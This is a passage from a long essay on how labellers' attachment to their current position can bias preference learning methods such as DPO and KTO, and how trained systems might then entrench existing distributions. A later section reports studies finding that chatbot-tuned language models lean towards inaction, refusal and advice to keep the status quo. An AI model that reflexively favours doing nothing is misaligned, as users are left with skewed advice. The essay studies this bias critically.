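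A developer who has no information about labellers can at least look for signs that relevant context is missing. Distributional preference learning, the method proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a spread of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide spread for the reliable package would suggest that labellers were judging it from different positions, but would not reveal what those positions were.

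### What would recorded positions add?

Calculating d and s required a survey that recorded each household's service and included households with each kind. If every household had reliable service, the answers would show only that d + s is 2.36, which is consistent with both an excellent package with no bonus and a mediocre one with a large bonus.

Even with data from both groups, the calculation assumed that the groups had the same bonus and otherwise valued the packages equally. If the bonus differs between groups, the survey's figures are consistent with very different conclusions.

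| Bonus in the reliable group | Bonus in the outage group | Real difference, d |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 4.66 | 2.36 |
| 4.66 | 0 | −2.31 |

Each row would produce both groups' choices. If only the outage group has a bonus, the reliable package is much better, and those households keep the cheaper one just because they already have it. If only the reliable group has a bonus, the cheaper package is much better. If households have adapted to their outages, d may differ between the groups, and there may be no bonus.

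People who start with neither option can help separate these possibilities. Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate included such a group and assigned the starting objects at random. Applying the bonus formula to the two classes that started with an object gives a d of −0.05 and an s of 2.14. With these values, the formula predicts that 49 per cent of students who started with nothing would choose the mug. Of the 55 students in that group, 56 per cent chose it, and chance could explain the difference. If 56 per cent is the true rate, the bonus was about 1.9 for a mug and 2.4 for chocolate.

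Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the general rule for separating bias from quality. Their method adds one number per labeller to DPO, which measures how much that person favours replies with a chosen feature, such as length. They prove that the answers determine how labellers' biases differ, provided that shared comparisons link the labellers. The average bias remains unknown, because making everyone one point more biased towards long replies, while making long replies one point worse, leaves every predicted answer unchanged.

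The electricity table shows the same problem. The two groups' biases towards the reliable package always differ by 4.66 points, and any value of d will fit if both biases shift to compensate. We got d = 0.02 by assuming equal bonuses in opposite directions, which sets the average bias at zero.

Ferrara and colleagues tested their method by adding signatures to replies, using names associated with a gender and a race. They simulated 60 labellers whose known biases averaged about one point for each feature. With a bias of that size, the favoured reply would win 73 of 100 comparisons between otherwise equal replies. Ordinary DPO produced an even stronger preference. A model that had used both kinds of name equally used the favoured kind 96 per cent of the time after training. Their adjusted method removed 81 to 95 per cent of that shift.

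With real labellers, the method removed about half of the increase in reply length that DPO caused. The data contained 30,847 judgements from 227 people and are one of the few public datasets that identify the labellers. Neither test involved starting endowments. To adapt the method to them, a developer would need to record what each labeller started with, because a lease that is the status quo for one labeller would be a change for another.

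The data don't determine the average bias, so a developer must also choose it. Ferrara and colleagues suggest either keeping the feature as common as it was before training or setting a target, such as using each kind of name half the time. They call this choice normative, meaning it depends on a view about how the system ought to behave.

### Can behaviour show whether the bonus is a mistake?

Knowing the size of the bonus would not tell us whether a system should honour it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why watching people for longer cannot settle this. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner. The planner contains all the person's biases and turns those wants into actions, which are all an observer sees.

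A household that keeps whichever electricity package it already has might value the packages equally and stay put out of habit, so that the bonus for the current package is a bias. It might instead value continuity and choose perfectly, so that the bonus is part of what it wants. It might even hate its current package and always choose what it likes least. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Whatever a system does based on behaviour alone, it may fall short of what the person wants by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

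Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The perverse household takes barely more code than the sensible one, because the program only has to reverse both the wants and the planner. The explanation that people want whatever they do is among the shortest. An explanation that people would find reasonable needs extra detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences bids for chocolate more than bids for wine.

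That last step is argued rather than proved, and the result also depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the main conclusion seems right. Separating people's wants from their biases requires assumptions that can't be learned from their behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and often agree on them. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes can also help, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

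A developer who subtracts the bonus is therefore assuming that it is a bias. Leaving it in also requires an assumption, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry model then counts the bonus as part of an option's value and weights it by how many labellers hold that option.

### When caution looks like value

Some researchers build a model of human bias into the learner. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot moving among pedestrians. Collisions are rare but serious, so people's attitudes to risk should affect which movements they prefer.

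Suppose an action has an equal chance of gaining two points or losing one. It is worth half a point on average, but a person who gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains will turn it down. A reward model built on the assumption that people choose the highest average value can fit the refusal only by scoring the bad outcome below minus two points. It may then apply that score where nobody would experience the outcome as a loss, for instance because they expected it all along.

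Tung and colleagues compared a learner that assumes people judge options by their average outcome with one that uses prospect theory and estimates loss aversion from people's choices. They simulated a robot with seven possible movements and ran each movement 50 times in each scene to sample its possible outcomes. They also simulated the people. Some judged options by their average outcome, some had Tversky and Kahneman's median loss aversion of 2.25, and some had a stronger loss aversion of 3.

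When the simulated people were loss averse, the prospect-theory learner kept improving with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's choices remained worse. The simpler learner did better when the simulated people chose by averages, because the prospect-theory learner's extra quantities only made learning harder.

This supports the view that a reward model's scores can misrepresent an attitude to risk as a difference in value. It is weak evidence that prospect theory would improve real systems, because the simulated people followed the exact formula that the successful learner used. Real labellers vary more, and the American surveys that found around half of people to be loss tolerant suggest that assuming a single level of loss aversion for everyone would be wrong for many of them.

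### Judging against the best available

Other work models labellers as judging against a baseline, without assuming loss aversion. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The usual approach assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. But that assumption would favour a car speeding towards a wall over one that has just escaped with a scrape, because the speeding car has not hit anything yet.

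Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, or how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done from where it started. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)],

where V is the most that the agent could still earn from a given position. The clip with less regret is more likely to win, according to the usual σ formula. Suppose a delivery van starts from a position worth 40 points, and both clips cost it two points in fuel. In one it reaches a position worth 42, for a regret of zero. In the other it wanders to a position worth 38, for a regret of four. A model that counts only collected reward predicts a tie, while the regret model predicts that the efficient van will win 98 per cent of the time.

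They tested this with 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game. On the usual measure of error, where guessing scores 0.69, the regret model scored 0.57 and the ordinary model 0.62. The regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary model, which is a real but modest improvement. Both models led to nearly perfect play when they had plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce.

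Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best behaviour, which is not always true of comparisons based on collected reward. If each step in a game subtracts a point, the van should hurry to its destination, but if each step adds a point, it should stay out forever. Comparing equally long clips by collected reward gives the same answers in both games, so a learner could not tell the games apart.

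Kim, Cho and colleagues apply the idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Their method treats a preference between unfinished pieces of reasoning as a judgement about where each is likely to lead and what the model could have done instead. They report consistent gains on mathematical problems and human preference datasets.

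However, regret does not explain the bonus for a current option. When two complete outcomes start from the same position, as when a household compares two electricity packages, V(start) appears in both regrets and cancels out, leaving the ordinary model. A baseline can change such a comparison only if the household treats amounts below it differently from amounts above it, as in loss aversion.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

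Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train language models on single replies that people have marked desirable or undesirable, because these labels are easier to collect than comparisons. It was not designed to handle labellers' reference points, though its name may suggest that.

For each reply y to a prompt x, the training program first calculates

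r = ln[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training would give that reply and π₀ is the probability that a frozen earlier copy would give it. If the reply has become ten times as likely, r is about 2.3. It is negative if the reply has become less likely.

The program then estimates a reference point, z₀, which is the average of r over the replies the model would now produce. This average measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. Generating new replies at every step would be slow, so the program takes a small batch of examples, matches each prompt with a reply to a different prompt, and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the result is negative, the program uses zero.

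Next, the program gives the reply a value:

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if people marked it desirable, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if they marked it undesirable.

The constant β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs weight desirable and undesirable replies. With z₀ at 0.3, β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, a reply that has become ten times as likely has a value of 0.55 if desirable and 0.45 if undesirable. Training adjusts the model to increase these values. Making all replies of a broad type more likely helps little because it also raises z₀, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable ones.

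The reference point therefore comes from the model's own output and doesn't depend on what the labeller owns, earns or is used to. KTO uses the same z₀ for landlords and tenants who rate the same reply about rent. If tenants mark the reply undesirable because it would raise their rent, KTO treats their marks like any others.

The default settings don't include loss aversion either, since both weights are 1. After adjusting for the number of replies of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weighting desirable replies 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones. Ratios above 1 are the opposite of loss aversion, although they suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on undesirable replies.

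KTO performed as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The reference point contributed to this. Removing it lowered one model's score by 4.0 percentage points on a test of school mathematics and by 3.6 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These results are good reasons to use KTO but not evidence that it recovers what labellers would want from a different starting position.

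In a divided pool, KTO could favour the majority more strongly than a Bradley-Terry model does. Suppose 75 per cent of labellers mark a reply desirable, which is about the share favouring the reliable package in the pool where 80 per cent of households have a reliable supply. A Bradley-Terry model stops widening the score gap at about 1.1, where its predictions match the answers. KTO's formula with equal weights has no such stopping point, because the 75 per cent always outweigh the 25 per cent. Training keeps pushing the reply above the reference point, though in smaller and smaller steps. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, since contradictory labels are often noise. In the electricity example, those labels would come mostly from the households with frequent outages.

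They also prove a limit on what any method can learn about reference points from comparisons alone. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same answers as scores of 0 and −1, so comparisons cannot show which pair is right. But if zero is the reference point, the first pair contains a gain and the second contains a loss, and people could feel quite differently about them.

A later method adds another part of prospect theory, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adjusts training to imitate this tendency, and finds that models trained on suitable existing data can then match models trained on fresh replies. But it assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's replies the way they misjudge the odds in money gambles. The results show that the adjustment helps training, which it could do even if that assumption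 is wrong.

### What labellers are used to

A labeller who owns nothing relevant may still use their usual AI system as a reference point. Someone accustomed to long, friendly replies might experience a short one as a loss, while someone used to a terse system might find the same reply normal. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a similar effect over a shorter period. They expect the replies a person has recently rated to have too much influence on that person's sense of what a model can produce, but they did not test this.

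Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the mathematics for a related problem. They suppose that a labeller's scores depend on a temporary state, such as the strain of reading distressing material for weeks. The reward model then fits the average of the answers people give in different states. If the states vary independently around a stable preference, they act like noise and matter less as the data grow. But if most labellers are in a similar state for a long time, averaging doesn't remove the effect.

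The same reasoning would apply to familiarity. If most labellers had spent a year with one popular assistant, they could come to use its habits as the baseline for judging its successors, and collecting more labels from the same people would not remove the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no new data, and they focus more on strain than on habit.

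Existing datasets may help little in measuring such effects. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets often record when a labeller gave an answer and sometimes who the labeller was, but usually not what that person had seen before. Even with a dataset that tracked individuals, researchers would have trouble separating habit from taste, because people who like long replies may choose assistants that write them. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning labellers a terse or a wordy assistant for a few weeks, much as Knetsch handed out mugs and chocolate, and then asking everyone to rate the same replies.

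## Do systems trained on such answers preserve the existing distribution?

A reward model that overrates the current option changes nobody's income until somebody uses its scores. For training to preserve the existing distribution, four things have to happen in turn:

1. People's answers favour what they or others already have.
2. The learner counts that preference as part of an option's value.
3. The finished system acts or gives advice accordingly.
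4. Its actions or advice keep incomes and rents where they were. People then go on judging by the same baselines, including the people who label the next round of data.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps in the list. Experiments and surveys support the first step, at least for things people hold or rely on. The second follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, which can represent a bonus for the current option only as a higher score. For the third, studies have found that some language models lean towards inaction, but inaction doesn't always preserve a distribution. The fourth rests mostly on mathematics and simulations. If any step holds only weakly, the whole effect will be weaker. For example, a rent adviser biased towards current rents would preserve very little if landlords and tenants ignored it.

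### A system that counts losses

Charité and colleagues point out that concern about losses can justify leaving a good deal of inequality in place, even when nobody earned their starting amount and a transfer would not discourage work. Without that concern, a planner who wants the largest total welfare, and who assumes each extra dollar benefits a person less than the last, would give everyone the same amount.

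The two strangers with $5 and $15 can show how large the difference might be. Suppose a system moves t dollars from the richer person to the poorer one and chooses t to maximize

W = √(5 + t) + √(15 − t) + 0.05t − 0.10t.

The square roots measure how well off each person is with their final amount. The last two terms add 0.05 for each dollar the poorer person gains and subtract 0.10 for each dollar the richer person loses. These weights are illustrative, but their two-to-one ratio is close to the average in the meta-analysis of loss aversion.

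Without the last two terms, the best transfer is $5. With them, moving a little more money is worthwhile only while

1/(2√(5 + t)) − 1/(2√(15 − t)) > 0.05.

The left side is how much more an extra dollar is worth to the poorer person than to the richer one. It starts at 0.095 and falls to 0.05 when t is about $2.02. The system therefore stops when the two people have about $7 and $13, having reduced the gap from $10 to about $6.

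| Weight on each dollar lost | Best transfer | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, the same as for gains | $5.00 | None |
| 0.075 | $3.44 | $3.10 |
| 0.10 | $2.02 | $6.00 |
| 0.125 | $0.80 | $8.40 |
| 0.145 or more | None | $10.00 |

A loss weight 2.9 times the gain weight is enough to stop the transfer altogether. But the best transfer depends on the size of the two weights as well as their ratio. If both weights double, to 0.10 and 0.20, losses still count twice as much as gains, yet the best transfer is again zero. Measuring loss aversion is therefore not enough to determine the best transfer, because someone also has to decide how much gains and losses should matter compared with final amounts.

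With the original weights, the system would also leave the starting split alone if each person had between $7 and $13. Whoever started moderately richer would stay richer, even if a coin flip had decided who that was. The system therefore only partly preserves the existing distribution, because it narrows large gaps and keeps smaller ones.

A system trained on people's actual answers might not behave like this, because reference points can shift many answers without changing which one is most popular. Most choosers in the $20 experiment made the two strangers equal even when the strangers knew their starting amounts. A system that picked the most popular division would therefore give each stranger $10, despite the extra people who moved nothing.

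### Do people get used to the new amounts?

Most real distributions involve recurring incomes, so the effect of a transfer also depends on how people's reference points change. Suppose the $5 and $15 are yearly incomes.

In the simplest case, people gradually stop caring about the old amounts and form no new reference points. If the gain and loss weights both halve each year, and the system chooses again each time, the yearly transfer rises from $2.02 to $3.44, then to $4.21 and $4.60. It approaches $5, so the inequality disappears.

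It seems more likely that people get used to whatever they now have. The richer person would then regard $13 as theirs and experience any further transfer as a new loss. A system that considered only the next year would stop there, because the first transfer had already reached the point where moving more money would do as much harm as good. The split would stay at about $7 and $13 indefinitely, even though the richer person no longer missed the original $15.

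The result changes if the system looks ten years ahead and people feel the gain or loss only in the first year. One year of disappointment is then weighed against ten years of benefit, and the best choice is to transfer $4.68 immediately. Fading reference points therefore help the poorer person much more if the system takes later years into account. A labeller who objects to a rent change may be reporting how it would feel in the first month, which is weak evidence of how it would feel in the tenth year.

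People could also mind losing something more the longer they have held it. Suppose the weight on losses starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.01 for each year the system delays. The best transfer falls to $1.50 after one year, $1.02 after two and nothing after five, so the delay itself would weaken the case for a transfer.

There is little evidence about how fast either process happens. In Charité and colleagues' tax question, people chose only slightly lower rates for the older income. If this difference reflects hardening, it is much slower than in the example, and the difference may have had other causes. Charité and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Jones, which found that homeowners were more likely to contest a property valuation if it was higher than the previous year's. This suggests that a baseline can be only a year old. Both processes could also happen together, with people updating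 their baselines and defending them more strongly over time.

### When the present state counts as evidence

A learner can acquire a preference for the status quo without asking anyone a question. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room, so the robot can infer that she took care not to break it.

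The algorithm gives a weight to each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each possible set of weights, it works out what Alice would probably have done and how likely those actions were to produce the room's current state. It then chooses the weights that make that state most probable and adds the resulting reward to the reward for reaching the door.

This method has a status quo bias by design. Shah and colleagues note that the inferred reward very likely scores the present state highest and "will usually prefer the status quo". If Alice's instructions require a change, the inferred reward can conflict with the reward based on her instructions, and the robot's behaviour depends on how much weight the designer gives each.

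The robot still acted despite this bias. In one small simulated world, it saw apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In another, it put a new battery in a toy train to keep it running. A simpler method that penalized every departure from the present state picked no apples, and broke a moving train so that the train would stay in the same place. Learning why people made something can therefore lead a system to continue their work, which penalizing change cannot do.

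But the same reasoning could go badly wrong with a distribution of resources. In a town with a few large houses and many cramped flats, a learner might conclude that the residents wanted this arrangement because it is the one they have. The strength of that evidence depends on who could have changed the housing. Suppose residents who wanted unequal housing would end up with it 90 per cent of the time. If residents who wanted equal housing could usually get it, they would end up with unequal housing perhaps 10 per cent of the time, so unequal housing would be nine times as likely where residents wanted it as where they wanted equal housing. If most of them had no power to change anything, they would also end up with unequal housing 90 per cent of the time, and the learner could not infer from it which kind of housing residents wanted.

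Shah and colleagues' algorithm can make this kind of distinction when it has a model of what causes what. It did not infer that Alice liked the train's current position, because the train moved by itself. But the algorithm assumes that one person produced the present state, whereas a housing market results from the actions of many people with conflicting aims and unequal power. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals in future work.

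The algorithm also needs the number of steps Alice has taken. If that number is wrongly set to 100 when she has collected two apples, the algorithm infers that she doesn't care much about apples. Similarly, a learner could infer from decades of slow progress on housing that nobody wanted better housing, even though tenants had been trying and failing to get it.

A later paper, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), makes the underlying assumption more explicit by showing that a learner can treat the present state as something a human chose from the set of possible states. This makes sense for a clean carpet that Alice has walked around, but much less sense for a low wage that a worker accepted because nobody offered a higher one. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the original method to more complex simulated robots, which reproduced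 a skill after seeing a single state. These robots are very different from a system that sets rents, so the work is better evidence of how a learner could mistake what exists for what people want than evidence that current products do so.

### Votes from players with unequal endowments

Training on the choices of people with unequal endowments need not preserve the inequality. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system on votes in an investment game played for real money in groups of four. One player received 10 coins every round, while each of the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then determined how to share it. After ten rounds under each of two rules, players voted on which to use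 again.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule paid players mainly according to how much of their own endowment they contributed. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone contributes half. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. Splitting it in proportion to the share of endowment contributed gives everyone 3.2 coins, while splitting it in proportion to the number of coins contributed gives the richer player 8 and each of the others 1.6.

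| Basis for payment | Richer player's total after the round | Each poorer player's total after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Coins contributed | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| Share of endowment contributed | 8.2 | 4.2 |

The trained rule broadly followed the second row, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their endowment. It reduced the initial imbalance and beat every rival in the overall vote.

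| Rival | Vote for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66% |
| Payment by coins contributed | 61% |
| Payment by share of endowment contributed | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximized their own earnings | 57% |
| Human referees | 63% |

The trained rule's performance against payment by share of endowment varied with how unequal the endowments were. When they were most unequal, the trained rule received only 47 per cent of the vote, which was not reliably different from a tie.

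Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Compared with the system trained on votes, these referees were reluctant to give the richer player a low payout. They also gave poorer players too little reward for contributing a large share of what they had. The system therefore did more to offset the starting inequality than people who were trying to win the same kind of vote.

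The game's design helped produce this result. Whenever endowments were unequal, the poorer players outnumbered the richer one three to one, so self-interest alone could win a majority for redistribution. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. If most voters were well off, the same procedure might protect their advantage.

The rule also shared out a fund without taking away anyone's endowment. Players received the same number of coins each round and could keep them all, so nobody had to vote to give up something they already had. A tax on existing income could meet more resistance.

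Players also tried both rules before voting, which removed some of the uncertainty that can make people stay with a familiar option. The game presented equal shares as the default by showing each player's equal share before showing how the referee had changed it. Equal shares still lost by about two to one, so players were not strongly attached to that default.

Some inequality remained for reasons unrelated to reference points. The rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players gave most of the fund to the poorer players. The richer human player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, even the poorer players. To win votes, a system therefore had to give the richer player some reason to contribute.

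A more direct test would randomly assign endowments to labellers, train one system on the richer labellers' answers and another on the poorer labellers' answers, and compare how the two systems divide money. The investment game comes close, because Koster and colleagues assigned endowments at random and trained on people's choices. But they combined votes from players in different positions into a single rule, so the results cannot show how much a player's endowment changed what the system learned.

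### Advice to do nothing

Language models affect distributions mainly through the advice they give and the actions they take for users. In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models from 2024 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. The finding held up in a study with another 474 people and in one with 491 people that used everyday problems adapted from Reddit.

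404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and models answered questions such as one about a person who hates their job, which helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it only required carrying on as before. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar pattern in public policy. The models were more likely than people to recommend keeping the status quo when asked whether to legalize a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

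The fourth study compared versions of the Llama 3.1 model to find the cause of the bias. According to Dolan, the version trained only on large amounts of text did not show the bias, while the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed it strongly. A third version, Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not show it either. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chatbot use probably produces the bias.

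This is good evidence against the idea that models simply absorb the bias from human writing, although it comes from a single model family. It does not show that labellers' attachment to their own positions caused the bias. Fine-tuning a chatbot involves more than comparisons between replies, and labellers may prefer cautious advice because bad advice to act seems more harmful than bad advice to wait. Centaur's result also suggests that the kind of human data matters, since Centaur learned from people's choices in experiments, whereas chatbot developers train largely on which replies people approve of.

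A preference for inaction is also different from a preference for the existing distribution. *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes status quo bias from omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. The two biases can lead to opposite advice when a change is already under way. If a council has scheduled a cut in housing benefit, a model with omission bias would advise against stopping it, and tenants would lose income. The same model would protect tenants' income if no cut were scheduled, because it would advise against introducing one.

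*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with pairs of questions like these. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless told to stop, and the question is whether to say so. A model that answers no to both has chosen inaction each time, even though the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Lee and colleagues wrote 218 such pairs and tested eight models, six of which were the smaller and larger versions from three model families.

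| Model family | Answered no to both, smaller model | Answered no to both, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

A model that answered at random would answer no to both a quarter of the time, but it would answer yes to both just as often. These models rarely answered yes to both, and the smaller Gemma model did so in only 0.9 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not part of a pair, showed the opposite pattern, answering no to both in 6.3 per cent of cases and yes to both in 22.7 per cent.

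The figures overstate how common the bias would be in a broader set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. Double noes averaged about 30 per cent in those cases and 17 per cent in random samples from the 657 available dilemmas. Models gave fewer double noes when prompted to consider moral principles before answering, though they sometimes became more likely to favour action both times. The larger model in each family also had less omission bias, so the effect may be weaker in the most capable current systems.

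Cheung and colleagues found a separate tendency for most models to answer no, which made their advice depend on how a question was worded. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this tendency reflects resistance to change. Huang tested ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording of the question, the order of the answers and the labels attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent bias, but almost all of it came from the word "no" and the position of that answer. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased on the usual test, but it strongly preferred affirmative verdicts whatever the labels were. Someone who asks a model only once whether to change a rent rule could easily mistake either bias for a judgment about the rule.

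Maier told Dolan that the research did not examine how people react to the models' advice. A model's leaning towards inaction may have little effect on a user who has already decided to ask for a pay rise. It could matter more if an employer relied on a model to recommend everyone's pay.

### Could feedback keep old baselines in place?

Lock-in lasts only if the system influences the people or conditions that supply its future training data. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this for personal assistants that both learn and influence a user's values. They warn that developers usually treat those values as a fixed target, although people's values and circumstances change.

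The model tracks the user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would best suit current conditions. At each step, the user moves a fraction w of the way towards what suits current conditions and a fraction a towards the assistant's picture. The assistant closes a fraction b of the gap between its picture and the user's actual values. If conditions change at a steady rate and other people have no influence, the user's values fall behind by

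(a + b) / (b × w) steps.

With the paper's default settings (a = b = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence (a = 0), it is 20 steps. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24, so most of the extra delay comes from the assistant's outdated picture of the user.

An assistant could affect reference points in a similar way. If it learned that a tenant considered $900 a normal rent, it might keep treating $900 as normal after local rents fell. The tenant would then be slower to ask for a reduction.

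The same equations imply that the user eventually catches up after a single sudden change, so the effect is a delay rather than permanent lock-in. The slowest part of the adjustment takes about 2.3 times as long with the default influence as without it, and more than six times as long if the influence is five times as strong.

The delay becomes more serious if institutions also respond to people's values. Slow changes in values then slow the institutions, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions follow people's values as quickly as people respond to conditions, society without the assistants changes at half the speed of the outside pressure, compared with a third of the pressure's speed with the default assistants.

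To reduce the delay, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant weaken its influence and update its picture of the user faster when the user falls behind. But this requires a way to determine which values suit current conditions. The simulation specifies those values, whereas people often disagree about them when the subject is rent or tax. The harm from a fixed level of influence also results partly from the model's assumption that the assistant can only pull users towards their past values and never helps them understand a change. Tomašev and colleagues tested these ideas with mathematics and simulations, not with people.

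Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a feedback loop that involves many users and one AI system. The users hold beliefs about some fact, the system learns from all of them, and it then reports a combined belief back. Users treat the report as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they told the system, so they count their own opinions twice. Let x be how much the system trusts each user and y how much each user trusts the system, where 1 means as much as it or they trust their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes locked into a false belief if

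number of users × x × y > 1.

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. This makes lock-in look almost unavoidable for a popular system, but Qiu and colleagues note that people's trust may fall as the group grows. Fact-checking and information from outside the loop could also counteract lock-in.

They then used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on a position near one end of the scale. When the topic was the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, their average view moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9. Few of them may have held these final views at first, so a feedback loop could also entrench a distribution different from the present one.

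Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from a dataset covering 167,062 users of a ChatGPT site. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates were of a decline, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics in chatbot messages is weak evidence about people's values, and weaker still about their incomes.

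Changes in people's views affect a distribution only when employers, landlords or governments act on them. AI agents could affect it directly. An agent that renews leases could keep a rent at $900 without persuading anyone that $900 is fair, and the tenant who pays it might later use $900 as the baseline when labelling a new set of replies.

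## Is attachment to one's current position an error or a value?

An agent that renews a lease at $900 because the landlord and tenant are used to that rent may be respecting something they care about or repeating a mistake they share. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that watching them for longer won't reveal which, so somebody has to make a judgement. Economists who study loss aversion have mostly avoided making one. Charité and colleagues quote two reviewers of the field, Ted O'Donoghue and Charles Sprenger, who thought the main obstacle was perhaps the question of whether feelings of gain and loss "should be given normative weight", meaning whether a planner who wants people to be well off should count those feelings or correct for them.

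### Losses, plans and expectations

The simplest reason to count people's attachment to their current position is that losses hurt. If losing $100 makes one person feel much worse and gaining $100 makes another feel only a little better, a planner who ignores the difference ignores part of what happens to them. The feeling doesn't have to be rational to matter. A doctor choosing between an injection and an equally good tablet would consider a patient's fear of needles.

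People's choices reflect how much they expect a loss to hurt, and they may be wrong about that. Kermer and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, asked people to predict how they would feel about winning or losing small sums in a gamble. People expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but the losses hurt less than predicted, partly because people found ways to explain them away. This result may not hold for larger losses. Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany and found that those who had lost a job did not, on average, fully regain their earlier satisfaction with life, even after finding new work. A labeller may therefore overestimate the pain of a slightly higher bill but not the pain of an eviction.

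People also plan around what they have. If a family chose its flat to be near a school, a rent increase could force it to move the children to another school or give up a job nearby. A newcomer would not face this disruption, which would harm the family even if it had no loss aversion. The disruption is a good reason to give people notice and phase changes in, but a weaker reason never to change anything, since people can adapt most plans within a few years.

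A stronger claim is that people are entitled to what the rules led them to expect. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, described property as a basis of expectation and thought that protecting expectations should normally come before equality. He also saw that this left room for redistribution. For example, the state could take more from estates without close heirs, because distant relatives had not been counting on the money.

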